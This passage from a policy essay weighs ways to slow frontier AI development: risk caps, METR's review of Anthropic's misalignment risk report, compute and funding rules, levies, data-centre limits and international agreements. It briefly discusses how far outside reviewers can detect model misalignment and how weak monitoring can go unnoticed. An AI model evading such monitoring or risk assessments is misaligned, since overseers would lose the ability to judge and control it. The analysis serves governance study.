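In August the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, published *How to Pace the US Frontier*. According to Gan, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap that risk. The group judges the cap would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent.

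A risk cap has an advantage over a plain speed limit because it lets a company go faster if it makes its systems safer. Safety research then becomes a way to get ahead of rivals. Unfortunately, companies can also get ahead by making the risk look smaller than it is.

A cap that binds only American companies may also help a foreign competitor. In Gan's two-country model, a similar rule, a ceiling on monthly risk, made the world more dangerous when the rival country kept racing. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent is best read as an estimate for a race only among American companies.

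### Whether outsiders can judge the risk

A government can enforce a cap only if somebody can estimate the risk. METR tried to estimate it in October 2026, when it reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk.

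On this evidence, Anthropic could carry on under a law that stopped only systems a regulator could show to be dangerous. It would fail under a law that required it to show convincingly that its models were safe, even though the reviewers thought the risk was probably low. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than the percentage lawmakers choose for a cap.

METR's reason for reassurance will also soon stop holding as models become more capable. The case for safety will then depend on the safeguards, which METR trusted less.

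The review is better evidence for giving outsiders access. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator or rival with only the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Even good access may not be enough to enforce a fine-grained cap on risk. Suppose a new system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the government allows at most 1 percent. An assessor's test passes every safe system and catches 80 percent of dangerous ones. A system that passes still has a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous. To meet the cap, the test would have to catch about 91 percent of dangerous systems, and nobody has a large collection of known dangerous systems on which to measure that rate.

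The speed of reviews matters as well. METR published its review about three months after the date to which Anthropic's claim applied. In the earlier example of fierce rivalry, a two-month lag is enough to end pacing when the danger is only just high enough to make rivals cooperate, so a review every few months might be too slow to deter cheating. Evaluators who work inside the company all the time could detect it sooner.

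On this evidence, outsiders can tell whether a company has working controls, whether it reports incidents and whether its safety argument has large holes. A government could enforce requirements on these points now, but it could not fairly punish a company for running a 2 percent risk when the cap is 1 percent.

### Rules on funding and rules on speed

A government that can't measure risk could instead require each developer to use a minimum share of its compute for safety, or limit the compute used for capability research. The table compares such rules in Gan's model when they bind all three developers. The lengths of the dangerous period, and the chance of catastrophe in the last row, are calculated from the paper's formulas.

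| Rule | What an inspector must check | Dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 months | 75 percent |
| At least 10 percent of compute for safety | Which work counts as safety | 17 months | 68 percent |
| At least 25 percent for safety | Which work counts as safety | 16 months | 54 percent |
| At most 10 percent for capability research | Which work counts as capability research | 28 months | 52 percent |
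| At most 5 percent for capability research | Which work counts as capability research | 33 months | 40 percent |
| No new computing power, with half still going to research | Chips, buildings and electricity | 32 months | 63 percent |

The funding rules shorten the dangerous period because developers race faster when safety work makes speed less dangerous. If developers could not speed up in response, the 25 percent rule would lower the risk to about 46 percent instead of 54. Developers also race faster if audits make safety research more productive without expanding it. For moderate improvements, this cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

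Developers under a speed rule still want to win the race, and one that secretly breaks the rule improves its odds. A speed rule therefore needs better inspection than a funding rule, under which a developer that cheats saves some money but does little harm to its rivals' chances.

Both kinds of rule depend on how research is labeled, and because some research serves both safety and capability, a company can choose the label that suits it. An inspector who sees that a cluster of chips is running can't easily tell what it is being used for.

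A levy would be much easier to check, because auditors would only have to confirm that companies had paid it. A 1 percent levy on this year's investment by the largest US cloud companies would raise about $8 billion for independent safety research. It would also end free riding among the companies that pay it. A levy fits the view that living people have enough reason to pay for safety, but like any funding rule, it would not address the race.

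A limit on data centres is probably the easiest rule to check among those that would control the speed of AI development. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new capacity each may build. The reasoning is that AI can speed up its own development only by adding massive computing power. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could measure their electricity use without seeing any company's code.

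That simplicity makes the rule less targeted. In the table, a complete freeze on computing power lasts longer than the 10 percent cap on research but leaves more danger, because it slows development most in the late stages, when systems are most dangerous. The freeze also takes capacity from customers. A limit in gigawatts is weaker than a freeze, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

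These measures can be combined. A limit on data centres or research compute could provide a delay, and a levy could pay for the research that makes the delay worthwhile.

### Who benefits from the rules

Critics suspect that the companies calling for rules want protection from competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the same charge among the criticisms of the July letter. Others were that the letter was naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also sees a commercial motive, since investors may not like companies spending billions on a race to build the biggest models.

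The charge is plausible. If outside evaluation costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of a $50 billion compute budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. A common speed limit also tends to keep companies in their present order, because a challenger can't catch up by working faster. In Gan's model, developers who care only about money are worth more under a common rule than in a race. So no one can tell from a company's support for a limit whether it is worried about safety or profit.

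The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to the most capable systems. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that Amodei wants the rules to exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This exemption would protect firms that build products on existing models, but it would do less for a well-funded newcomer about to reach the frontier, the competitor that established developers have most reason to fear.

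A company that slows down alone leaves most of the danger in place, which is a better answer to the complaint that developers could simply stop. A company worried about the danger would therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone, though a cynical company might ask for the same rule.

A rule can be good even if its supporters have bad motives, but those motives are a reason to care who writes the details. The White House Accord looks worse than a law in this respect, because five of the largest American AI developers and their main chip supplier will meet to set standards that Congress may later adopt. Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US competition authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Public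 officials could reduce the risk further by setting the standards themselves and paying evaluators from a levy, so that a small company doesn't face the same fixed cost as a large one.

### What exists between countries

A national rule leaves foreign developers free to race. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amodei backed a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warned against a delay by the United States alone. A developer in an assurance game would take this position, but it is also a safe one for anyone who expects the condition to fail.

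Amodei's September essay made the condition harder to meet. In it, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry objected (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Some American critics agreed with Beijing's reading. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. Chip controls might give American developers time to slow down safely, but Chinese officials can hardly see a proposal that includes them as an offer of equal restraint.

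Scientists from the two sides have found it easier to agree. In September 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Venice and issued a joint statement calling AI safety a global public good. They wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt minimum measures, including registering advanced models and setting tripwires, or capability levels that trigger action. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines.

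The Venice group also proposed global funds for independent research on safety and verification, which would grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. The plan covers funding and inspection better than the White House Accord does, but it contains no general limit on the speed of AI development. Scientists cannot commit their governments to any of it, and two years later no international body has these powers.

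The United Nations has some parts of a global oversight system. In 2024 its members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which asks governments to take later generations into account but doesn't bind them. They also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. The panel can advise governments and the dialogue can bring them together, but neither has the power to inspect data centres or require anyone to pay.

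Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) compares the Geneva meeting with that summer's G7 summit at Évian, France, where the heads of AI companies joined the leaders of rich democracies. The two meetings took place within about six weeks of each other. The companies that a speed limit would bind were therefore represented at the G7 summit, while China and most of the people a catastrophe would harm were represented in Geneva.

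Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's second step is too narrow for a danger as large as he describes. It calls for a UN General Assembly process on how to verify limits on frontier AI, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

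Broad membership makes sense for testing standards, which more countries can use without weakening them. It makes less sense for a limit on the speed of AI development, because in Barrett's treaty model large groups often fail to cooperate where two countries would succeed. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so a body that could restrict American or Chinese systems would need the consent of both countries. They could agree on a limit first and let a wider group help design the inspections.

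A framework convention lets countries start before the details are settled. They first sign a treaty with general aims and regular meetings, then add binding protocols. The ozone treaties worked this way, with a framework in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposed a similar design for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). The Council of Europe's binding framework convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how fast developers may advance.

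Two years between framework and protocol was quick for a treaty, but it is longer than the whole dangerous period in Gan's racing case. For a framework to help with a danger this close, governments would have to negotiate the limit and the inspections at the same time as the general aims.

The dialogue between the United States and China is the only one of these arrangements limited to the two countries whose restraint matters most. The tests they plan to share could help with a later agreement, since inspectors from two countries can't enforce a limit if they disagree about what a model can do.
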